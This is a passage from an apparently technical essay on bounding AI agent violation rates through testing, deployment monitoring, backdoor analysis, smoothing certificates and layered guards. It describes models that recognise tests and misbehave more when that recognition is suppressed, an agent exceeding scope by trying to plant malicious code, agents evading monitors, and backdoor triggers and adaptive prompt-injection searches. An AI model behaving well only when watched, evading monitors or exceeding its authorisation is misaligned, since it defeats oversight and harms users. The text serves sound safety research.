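The model spotted standard coding and mathematics tests just as easily, at least 98.9% of the time. It relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the 5% of real conversations that it misjudged, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

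The two columns differ because a model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it during the task. Recognition makes a test result misleading only if it also changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 does not always put its awareness of tests into words, which makes such a change harder to detect.

Researchers have tried to measure how a model's behaviour changes when they suppress its recognition that it is being tested. They record the model's internal activations on pairs of texts, one presenting a situation as real and the other as fictional, and take the difference as a direction. Subtracting this direction while the model runs weakens its internal representation of being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such experiments on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and on longer simulated audits. According to *Balancing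 Rigor and Utility*, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%. Hua writes more cautiously in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that suppression sometimes raised the rate.

*Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case* reports that Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Misaligned behaviour increased again, especially cooperation with harmful users and system prompts. Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview in April were similar. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The evidence that models hide misbehaviour during tests is therefore stronger for misuse than for harm that no user asked for, the kind that matters most for side effects.

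Subtracting a direction may also affect a model's caution in ways unrelated to tests. In the Mythos Preview experiment, the versions that showed more awareness tended to misbehave more, which isn't explained simply by models behaving well when they think they are observed. Researchers can check suppression more cleanly on models they have deliberately trained to act differently in evaluations, because they know what behaviour it should reveal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues shifted such a model's behaviour towards what it does in deployment by intervening on its activations.

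Recognizing a test can also raise the measured rate of side effects, if the agent takes risks because it thinks nothing is real. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. The agent went beyond the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went beyond the scope in two of 500 runs. The agent often raised the possibility in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the institute does not yet know how far this influenced its actions. Such risk-taking can't be assumed to be limited to tests, because models in Anthropic's incidents believed that real systems were simulated.

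Some testers now decline to draw conclusions from tests that a model recognises. Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model showed many clear signs of recognising all of them as tests. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its brief evaluation were not substantial evidence either way.

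### Why more runs do not help

Suppose the agent can read a cue, such as the name of a requested file, that is present in every test run and in no deployment run. The agent's violation rate is *p*₁ when the cue is present and *p*₀ when it is absent. The test data depend only on *p*₁, so they provide no information about *p*₀, the violation rate in deployment. This is an extreme case of the shifts described in the previous section, which test data cannot reveal.

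Suppose a rule turns test data into an upper bound on *p*₀ that holds with 95% confidence for every possible agent. If an agent never commits a violation when the cue is present and always does when it is absent, *p*₀ is 100%, and the rule must give a bound of 100% in at least 95% of tests. An agent that never commits a violation, with or without the cue, produces the same test data, so the rule must give it a bound of 100% just as often, however many runs each test contains. The argument doesn't require the agent to intend anything or to have a concept of tests, so it applies equally to an agent that handles tidy test databases well but makes mistakes in messy real ones.

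If the agent recognises tests imperfectly, a bound survives but becomes looser. Let *d* be the share of test runs that the agent takes for tests and *e* the share of deployment runs that it takes for tests. Assume that its violation rate depends only on what it believes, and is otherwise the same in both settings. If the violation rate in testing is *p*, the rate in deployment is at most

*p* · max((1 − *e*)/(1 − *d*), *e*/*d*)

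With *d* at 99% and *e* at 5.4%, the factor is about 95. A bound of 0.1% in testing then supports a bound of only 9.5% in deployment, and getting the deployment bound down to 0.1% would take about 285,000 clean runs instead of 3,000. If *d* is 100%, no number of clean runs is enough. With the rates from simulated deployment, 5.12% and 5.38%, the factor is 1.05. These detection rates come from asking GPT-5.2 afterwards, so they only illustrate what an agent might notice during a run.

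### Making tests indistinguishable from use

The formula suggests making the two shares equal, and realistic simulation has partly achieved this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) simulates Claude Code by rebuilding its tools and message patterns and having another model play the user and the computer. The tasks were ordinary coding tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code. When models had to pick which of two records came from a test, the best was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

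The same models could still tell the institute's sabotage scenarios from real use. Souly and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the environment from the task. A better simulator removes clues such as implausible tool responses, but a request to retrain the model's own successor is suspicious in itself, because models rarely get such requests. The researchers point out that the measured rate is still correct if deployment contains the same tasks, since the agent would be equally suspicious there. But the bound doesn't apply to deployment if the scenario hardly ever occurs outside tests.

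A low average rate of test recognition can also hide a high rate on the tasks that matter most for safety. A reader commenting on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a forum post about the deployment simulation study, asked whether the replays that arouse suspicion are the ones that matter most for safety. In the GPT-6 Astra simulation, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. If those runs were otherwise typical and Astra behaved well in them only because it suspected a test, the true rate of severe flags would be about a tenth higher than the measured 0.063%. If Astra would have misbehaved in all of those runs without that suspicion, the true rate could be almost 10%.

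OpenAI repeated its comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol without the tasks on which either model had voiced suspicion. Severe flags fell by 57% on the remaining tasks, compared with 53% on all tasks. Voiced suspicion therefore does not explain the improvement, but this check cannot detect suspicion that a model did not voice.

Improvement on hand-built tests can be a poor guide to improvement in use. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that the share of runs attacking a planted target fell from 55.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with Astra, while severe flags in simulated deployment only halved. The critic concludes that training suppressed particular behaviours without removing their cause. OpenAI replies that it built no training environments to target that test. False alarms can also hide part of an improvement in flags, so the gap alone doesn't prove the critic's explanation.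 Whatever the reason for the gap, nobody could have calculated the improvement in simulated deployment from the improvement on the test.

### Measuring in deployment

A developer can remove the difference between testing and use by drawing the sample from use. If the rental firm picks runs for review at random, and only after they have finished, the agent cannot tell during a run whether that run will be reviewed. If 3,000 runs picked at random from one month contain no violations, the firm can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of that month's runs contained one. This holds even if the agent recognises every test or the month's runs depend on one another, because the randomness comes from the firm's choice of runs.

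Large developers already review far more than a sample of runs. OpenAI monitors tens of millions of coding runs by its staff and flags misaligned behaviour within 30 minutes, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. The same article reports that sabotage and scheming had appeared in synthetic tests but not in real use. An agent may behave well because it knows about the monitor, but the measured rate of misaligned behaviour remains accurate as long as the monitor stays on.

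Every violation found this way has already affected someone. Deploying first to the developer's own staff limits who is affected, though OpenAI cautions that internal use differs from external use. The count of violations also depends on a monitor that an agent may be able to evade, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did when testers instructed it to. The firm should therefore divide its bound by the monitor's sensitivity to violations that the agent tries to hide, which is probably lower than its sensitivity to careless ones. The result also covers only the inputs that arrived during the month, so an agent with a trigger that an attacker has planted but not yet used would pass the review.

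## Inputs chosen by an attacker

Most of the bounds so far concern inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker can choose the input. Anyone who can send the agent a message, or leave text on a web page or in a shared file that it will read, can word that text to cause a violation. Security researchers call this *prompt injection* when the text contains instructions that the agent's user never gave. The rental firm's agent is exposed to such attacks because it reads messages from strangers all day.

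### The average and the maximum

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a violation in a run with input *x*. Testing on random inputs bounds the average of *p*(*x*) over the test distribution, but an attacker can look for the input where *p*(*x*) is highest.

Suppose one message in a million contains a trigger, some odd combination of words that always makes the agent delete other customers' bookings. The agent does no harm on all other messages, so its violation rate is 10⁻⁶. A test of a million runs has a (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or 37%, chance of containing no trigger. The test would then give a 95% upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is correct because the true rate is lower. At 200 runs a day, the firm would meet a trigger by chance about once in 14 years. But an attacker who knows a trigger can send it at any time, and the agent will delete bookings each time.

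If the average of *p*(*x*) is at most 3 × 10⁻⁶, the inputs on which the agent always fails have a total probability of at most 3 × 10⁻⁶. To limit *p*(*x*) for one particular input, the tester divides the bound by that input's probability. For a stock message that makes up 1% of the traffic, this gives a limit of 0.03%. A particular message of 50 words is so improbable that the result is far above 100%, so the bound doesn't limit *p*(*x*) for that message.

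Larger tests find only the more common triggers, and an attacker who knows a rarer one loses nothing by its being rare.

### Planted backdoors

Triggers can arise by accident, but someone who trains a model or supplies its training data can also plant one, called a *backdoor*. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications that the company has not seen and finds it accurate. The company then tells applicants, for a fee, how to guarantee approval by making a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

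One of their constructions works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company builds this check into the classifier, which changes its answer when an application contains a hidden valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the classifier cannot feasibly find, by testing or searching, even one input on which it differs from the version without the check. A large enough test would eventually find the one-in-a-million trigger.

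For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also hide a backdoor from people who have the weights and the training data. The company training the network runs the honest training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. These networks are much simpler than a language model, but the result limits what any certificate can do. If a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in it, then no efficient algorithm can distinguish a robust classifier from a backdoored one in which a slight change to any input can flip the answer. An efficient check that approves the robust classifier would therefore almost always approve the vulnerable one too.

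Attackers with less access to a model are less able to hide a backdoor in it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who affect training only through the labels of poisoned examples, as in most published backdoors for language models. If training on 500 labelled examples installs the rule that recognises triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get a copy of the rule. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the backdoor and the defender's reconstruction worked when the rule used an easily learned secret, and both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn.

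The defender still needs to obtain a representative sample of triggers, which Kaneko treats as a separate problem. If triggers occur once in a million messages, random testing would take about 500 million runs to collect 500 of them.

Developers can also limit the damage from poisoned examples without finding them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) does this for agents that call tools, by dividing 50,000 training examples into 500 parts, training a model on each part and combining the models' answers by vote. A poisoned example can corrupt only the model trained on its part. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to change which tool the agent calls. This guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, but it covers only the choice of tool. It does not rule out errors in how the agent uses the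 tool, such as cancelling the wrong booking.

### Bounds against a fixed set of attacks

A tester can treat attacks like other inputs by drawing a sample from a large collection of them, running the agent on each and computing a Clopper-Pearson bound. The bound is valid for attacks drawn in the same way. Wang and colleagues certified each model against several ways of drawing conversations, and the results depended heavily on which one they used. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the median interval for the rate of catastrophic responses was 2.8% to 20.5% when a program picked questions at random and sometimes added a jailbreak, and 19.5% to 46.7% when the program adjusted its questions to the model's refusals.

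The attacker in such a test can be a program that adapts, as it was for the second figure. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) tests how agents choose among tools while such a program adapts over several rounds. Each complete sequence of rounds counts as one trial, so adaptation within a sequence does not invalidate the statistics. The certificate holds for a declared distribution of tools, and a program that adapts differently would require a new certificate.

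In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show how quickly low measured attack success rates can go out of date. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and human participants to design attacks for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defence, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate was 2% on a fixed benchmark and 96% with the new attacks. For two others, which rely on how the prompt presents the user's task, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%.

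The original 2% may well have been accurate. An upper confidence bound of 3% would then have been correct for the benchmark's attacks, but it would not have applied to later ones.

### Counting attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and a 95% chance after 300. A published success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

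VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, including those from a test in which the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives results for Opus 5 in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The last two rows of the table are Anthropic's counts by scenario, which an earlier section used to compare Opus 5 with the newer Fable 5.1.

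| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 per scenario | 1 of 14 scenarios |
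| Fable 5.1, computer use | 200 per scenario | 2 of 14 scenarios |

Agents have become much harder to attack in these tests. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The zero-violation formula then gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which the same attacker would succeed.

The formula for *k* attempts does not fit the first two rows. At 17.8% per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed 86% of the time and 200 would almost always succeed, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%. The likely reason is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. The later tests used 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14, so three scenarios probably withstood all 200 attempts while attacks on others succeeded after only a few. The five successful attempts against Opus 5 were also unevenly distributed. Spread evenly over 2,800 attempts, they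 would imply a 30% chance of success per scenario within 200 attempts, but all five occurred in one scenario, so attacks succeeded in 7% of scenarios.

This makes it hard to extrapolate from a small number of attempts. The 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts in the Gray Swan test is consistent with very different rates after 1,000. If all targets were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, each attempt would have a 0.13% chance of success, and the rate would reach 74% after 1,000 attempts. The rate would stay at 2.0% if attacks always succeeded against 2% of the targets and never against the rest.

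Adaptive attackers succeed more often than the formula predicts because they learn from failures. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker gets four features of the text right, such as its tone and its supposed sender, and each feature has ten options. A random guess succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, so 40 guesses have a 0.4% chance of success. If the attacker can tell from the agent's replies which features are right, they can work out one feature at a time and are certain to succeed within 40 attempts. Multilevel splitting saves runs similarly, by building on runs that came close.

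Real defences leak this kind of information. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the confidence scores of detectors, which are models that flag suspicious text. The search got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. Against another defence, it succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full information. An attacker can also run the search on a private copy of the agent and send only the finished attack to the victim, whose logs would contain a single attempt.

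### When an attack search fails

A successful attack proves that *p*(*x*) is high for at least one input, so it gives a lower bound on the maximum, but a failed search does not give an upper bound. If 100 independent runs of a search program all fail, the Clopper-Pearson method shows with 95% confidence that the next run of that program, with the same budget, has at most a 3% chance of success. This result applies only to that program, so another program or a person may still succeed on the first try.

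Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants together succeeded in all of them. All the cases in this set where the search failed were therefore still vulnerable.

An agent with a signature backdoor and one without it respond identically to every input that a feasible search would try. As with the agent that recognises every test, the search results therefore cannot support an upper bound below 100%.

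A failed search can still lower a reviewer's estimate of the probability that an attack exists. Suppose the reviewer is 90% sure that one exists and expects the search to have a 69% chance of finding it if it does. If the search fails, the estimate falls to 74%. Running the same search again would lower it by less, because the search tends to miss the same inputs each time. The 69% comes from the attacks and defences of 2025, and there is little reason to expect the same figure for a new agent.

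### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* does give a guarantee against every attack of a limited size, for one input at a time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, apply it to image classifiers. The method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Let *p* be a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer. The answer then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

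σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 99%, the radius is 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or alter 1,000 pixels by about 3% each.

The proof is based on the worst case consistent with *p*, in which a straight boundary separates the classifier's two answers and the attacker moves the image directly towards it. A move of length *d* lowers the probability of the original answer from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *d* is below σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

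The tester estimates *p* by counting, with an exact binomial bound like the ones used for violations. Counting works despite the attacker because, in smoothing, the defender adds fresh random noise after the attacker has chosen the input. An ordinary test relies instead on random inputs, which an attacker can replace.

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original one. It guarantees only that the answer will not change within the radius, so a wrong answer can be certified at a large radius. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, and at a radius of 3 for 12%.

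Certifying a large radius also takes many samples. If all noisy copies agree, 1,000 copies certify a radius of about 2.5σ at 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 certify about 3.8σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes such sample counts as impractical for large models and studies how much a certificate weakens with fewer samples. If a call to a guard cost one cent, certifying a single action with 100,000 samples would cost $1,000.

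### Text and tool outputs

Smoothing depends on a measure of distance under which small changes are harmless and an attacker can make only small changes. Both conditions are reasonable for a photograph with slightly altered pixels. Text is a sequence of separate tokens, so one cannot add Gaussian noise to it. Small changes to text can also be harmful, since inserting the word "not" can reverse an instruction. More importantly, when an attacker writes a whole e-mail or web page, there is no original from which to measure distance.

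Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing to neutralise backdoors without detecting them, but only if the defender knows how far a triggered input can be from a normal one. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a backdoor that still works despite the noise.

Some defences replace Gaussian noise with random edits. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives a certificate for SmoothLLM by assuming that the attacker's text stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. This assumption is plausible for the gibberish strings that some automated attacks produce, but an attack worded as a polite request in plain English usually still works after a few characters change.

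*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead hides random tokens of the user's message and takes a vote among many partly hidden copies. An edited token can affect only the copies that show it. In the paper's preferred setting, each copy shows 70% of the tokens, so a single edited token appears in 70% of the copies and could in the worst case decide the vote. This setting therefore cannot certify robustness to even one edit. The paper reports much larger radii because its theorem states a weaker condition than its proof derives.

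The condition in the proof requires hiding at least 90 tokens of a 100-token message to cover six edits, even if the copies vote unanimously. With that much hidden, the model answered 34% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. As an ordinary defence, the method cut the success rate of one automated attack from 84% to 1.2% at the 70% setting. But that rate was measured against a known attack, like the rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned.

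In *CAGE*, Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) consider it infeasible to smooth a classifier that reads an agent's transcript. Their guard reads only structured records returned by tools, with fields such as a source and a risk score. It approves an action only if the action would be allowed for every record in a declared neighbourhood of the one received. In their example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction after a credit check returns a score of 0.46. The limit is 0.60 for credit checks and 0.52 for sanctions screens. The neighbourhood allows the source label to be wrong and the true score to be up to 0.10 higher. Either error alone would leave the score under the limit, but both together could mean a score of 0.56 against a limit of 0.52, so the guard sends the case to a person.

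When the rules are available as a program, this guarantee covers every record in the neighbourhood and needs no sampling. Text on a web page may lead the agent to propose a bad action, but it cannot influence a guard that does not take it as input. The certificate does not cover fabricated records or compromised servers, so an attacker who controls the tool can return any score. It also requires a rule that determines from the record whether the action is safe, and no such rule can determine which booking a customer meant.

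### Conformal guards under attack

The guarantee for a conformal threshold relies on actions being exchangeable with the calibration data, and an attacker can produce actions that are not. Gendler and colleagues showed that small deliberate changes to images can break the usual guarantee, as *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes. They restored it by combining conformal prediction with randomised smoothing.

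For a guard, the idea works as follows. The guard computes its risk score, between 0 and 1, for many noisy copies of the input and averages the results. Let *h* be this average. A general version of the smoothing theorem shows that a change of size *r* to the input can move Φ⁻¹(*h*) by at most *r*/σ. The developer finds the threshold λ from unattacked data and then lowers it to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(λ) − *r*/σ)

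A harmful action that scored above λ before the attack will still score above the lowered threshold afterwards. If λ is 0.95, the new threshold is 0.74 for attacks of size σ and 0.36 for attacks of size 2σ. Lowering the threshold makes the guard stricter for all users, including those not under attack.

The developer has to choose *r* in advance, and the guarantee does not cover larger attacks. Later work mostly aims for smaller sets of possible answers at a given *r*. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) found that the original guarantee was flawed in practice and that the method tended to give large sets. It repaired the guarantee and made the sets smaller. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) replaced smoothing with neural network verification, which gives smaller sets but works only for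 networks that a verifier can handle.

*Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) avoids much of the extra strictness by using a weaker guarantee, which covers most changes of the permitted size instead of all of them. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the method as setting one threshold over the data and another over possible changes to each data point. The weaker guarantee suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, but an attacker can look for the changes it leaves out.

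Even if the developer chooses *r* correctly, the budget is an average over the unaltered actions. As with the recipient and account fields that Rahman and colleagues studied, the guard can stay within the budget while always letting through a rare kind of harmful action. An attacker who finds one, such as refunds to newly added accounts, can exploit it by asking for a refund, without noise or a hidden trigger.

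## Combining a measured rate with permissions, guards and backups

To decide whether to deploy an agent, a firm has to weigh the benefits against the harm it can expect. Over a year, the expected harm is

*H* = *N* · *p* · *c*

where *N* is the number of runs, *p* is the violation rate and *c* is the average loss per violation. The rental firm's agent handles 200 requests a day, or 50,000 in a year of 250 working days. If testing has shown a violation rate of at most 0.1%, the firm should expect at most 50 violations a year. Suppose it costs $100 to put right a wrongly cancelled booking. The expected harm is then at most $5,000, which the firm may well accept.

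But we can't tell from a test without violations which kind of violation would have come first, so the same bound also allows for 50 deletions of the whole bookings table. If each cost $1 million, the expected harm would be $50 million. Reducing that to $5,000 by testing alone would take about 30 million clean runs. Making the deletion impossible or less costly would take far less work.

Separate rates for each severity class show where permissions, guards and backups are most needed. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model graded harm from 0, for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. Among sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested,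 compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates do not apply to all sessions, because flagged sessions are unusually dangerous.

### Permissions and backups

Correctly set permissions reduce the rate of some violations to zero, whatever the agent does. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It now asks partners to verify before every cyber evaluation that the environment is sealed.

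Tight permissions also stop some legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests classifiers that predict which permissions a task needs. One removed a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and another in 11%. At the rental firm, 42 requests a day would fail or go to a clerk with the first classifier, and 22 with the second.

Backups lower the loss per violation without changing the rate. If hourly copies reduce the cost of a deleted table from $1 million to $2,000, the worst case above falls from $50 million to $100,000. The copies must be out of the agent's reach, or one action can destroy both the data and the backup, as nearly happened at PocketOS. The firm must also keep each copy for longer than it takes to notice a violation. Backups don't help once the agent has sent an e-mail or published a password.

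### When the agent and its guard fail together

Suppose the agent attempts a violation in 1 of 1,000 runs, and its guard missed 1 of 100 dangerous actions in a separate test. If the two failures are independent, a violation gets through in 1 of 100,000 runs. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion.

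If the agent and the guard do not fail independently, the only certainty is that they fail together no more often than either one fails, so the bound is still 1 in 1,000. The joint failure rate could be that high if the guard misreads the same messages as the agent. For example, the guard might stop 99% of planted deletions but approve every cancellation of the wrong booking, because it and the agent both take "the car for the weekend" to mean the same wrong booking.

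Shared models make this more likely. In an experiment with 18,000 tasks, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* had one agent hand its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association significantly, but using one from a different vendor had no significant further effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, this time with 48 programs written by coding agents, which again found substantial common failure.

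Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often guards failed together on 560 actions they should have blocked. Anthropic's study of auto mode allows a similar comparison between a guard and a person. Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command in the middle of a coding session, and ran auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

| Two layers | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
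|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges (Yang) | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge (Yang) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Auto mode and a person (Anthropic) | 11.0% and 86.4% | 9.5% | 10.4% |

The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only six of the 116 that the classifier missed. Adding a person after the classifier would have helped very little in this setting. People might do better if they saw fewer prompts, since the testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts.

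The fixed rules, which match patterns in the text of an action, seem to fail independently of the judges. But this result rests on seven joint misses, and Yang's planned test could not establish independence. Yang also wrote no attacks aimed at the guards, and the actions came from prepared collections rather than a running agent. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection they were not designed for, so failing independently is not enough to make a layer useful.

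A guard's own accuracy also doesn't predict how much it adds to other guards. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud systems, they missed 20% fewer dangerous actions, but the extension caught none that any group of three judges had missed.

A guard that reads the agent's explanations can also fail because of the agent's errors. Anthropic tested several monitors on records of past incidents and found that one offline monitor would probably have missed an incident because the agent's stated reasoning misled it. Other monitors would have caught the same behaviour.

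A guard is more useful when it has information that the agent did not have. The guard in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) first runs a command in a sandbox and examines the effects. In one case, a user asked for a database migration that also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because the user had requested exactly that. In the sandbox, the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the paper's guard blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran the migration without dropping the tables.

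### Measuring the guard on the agent's own violations

Whatever the dependence between agent and guard, the rate of violations that get through is exactly

P(attempt) · P(guard misses | attempt)

The second factor is the guard's miss rate on the violations this agent attempts, weighted by how often it attempts each kind. If that rate is at most 1%, the product of 1 in 100,000 is correct without assuming independence.

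To show with 95% confidence that a guard misses at most 1% of attempted violations, a tester needs 299 attempts with no misses. (The number rises to 368 if the attempt rate and the miss rate are each bounded at 97.5% confidence, so that the bound on their product holds at 95%.) At one attempt per 1,000 runs, collecting 299 takes about 299,000 runs. But 300,000 clean runs of the agent with its guard would directly show the same bound of 1 violation per 100,000 runs, so measuring the two rates separately saves nothing unless the tester can collect attempts in fewer runs. The tester can do this by restarting runs from dangerous situations, but then has to show that these represent the situations the agent gets into by itself.

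In ordinary use, the rental firm would see one attempt every five working days and need six years to collect 299. A developer with ten million runs a day would have enough attempts within an hour, but someone would still have to find them. They could not use the guard to do so, because the attempts it misses are the ones that matter most.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how scarce such data are. Anthropic had collected 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded what the user had authorised, and the guard missed nine of them (17%). It missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, though these were also a different kind of violation. The 52 real actions give a 95% upper bound of 28% on the guard's miss rate. For an agent that attempts a violation in 1 of 1,000 runs, the guard would therefore lower the bound on unblocked violations only to about 1 in 3,600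 runs. Even this may be optimistic, because Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the guard.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it, for example by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. The agent had presumably made the same mistake. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that they cannot influence it, but the classifier and the agent both still have to interpret the user's words.

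The miss rate per action also understates the risk per run if the agent tries again after a block. Auto mode escalates to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The firm should therefore count the runs in which any violation gets past the guard.

### A check that may be perfect

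Multiplication is also valid if the second layer is so simple that it may have no flaws at all. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, study such pairs of components. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, state the resulting bound:

P(both fail) ≤ P(first fails) · P(second is not perfect)

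A perfect second component never fails, and for an imperfect one the formula uses the worst case, in which it fails whenever the first does. Suppose the firm's engineers are 99% sure that a short database rule always stops the agent from changing other customers' bookings. If the agent attempts such a change once per 1,000 runs, the probability that one gets through in a given run is at most 1 in 100,000.

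This figure averages over the engineers' uncertainty and is not a long-run frequency. The rate is zero if they are right and may be as high as 1 in 1,000 if they are wrong. The argument does not apply to a learned guard, because nobody can reasonably believe that such a guard is perfect. This supports the view of the software developer Simon Willison, who has far more trust in a sandbox that deterministically restricts files and network connections than in auto mode.

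### Three layers that must all hold

The position paper by Bensalem and colleagues proposes three layers of checks in an *assume-guarantee* architecture, in which each layer guarantees, with some probability, what the next one assumes. The first checks the agent's plan against the user's intent and the applicable rules. The second checks that the agent may act in the current state of the world, and the third monitors the actions as they happen.

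They argue for three layers because the necessary information arrives at different times. No check can establish that a booking is still open until the rental firm's agent reads the database, or observe a command's effects until the command runs. They conclude that a design with fewer stages must either leave something uncertified or carry out all three stages inside one component. This is a good argument for checking at three points, but it doesn't show that the layers will fail separately.

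If the layers hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the probability that all three hold is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

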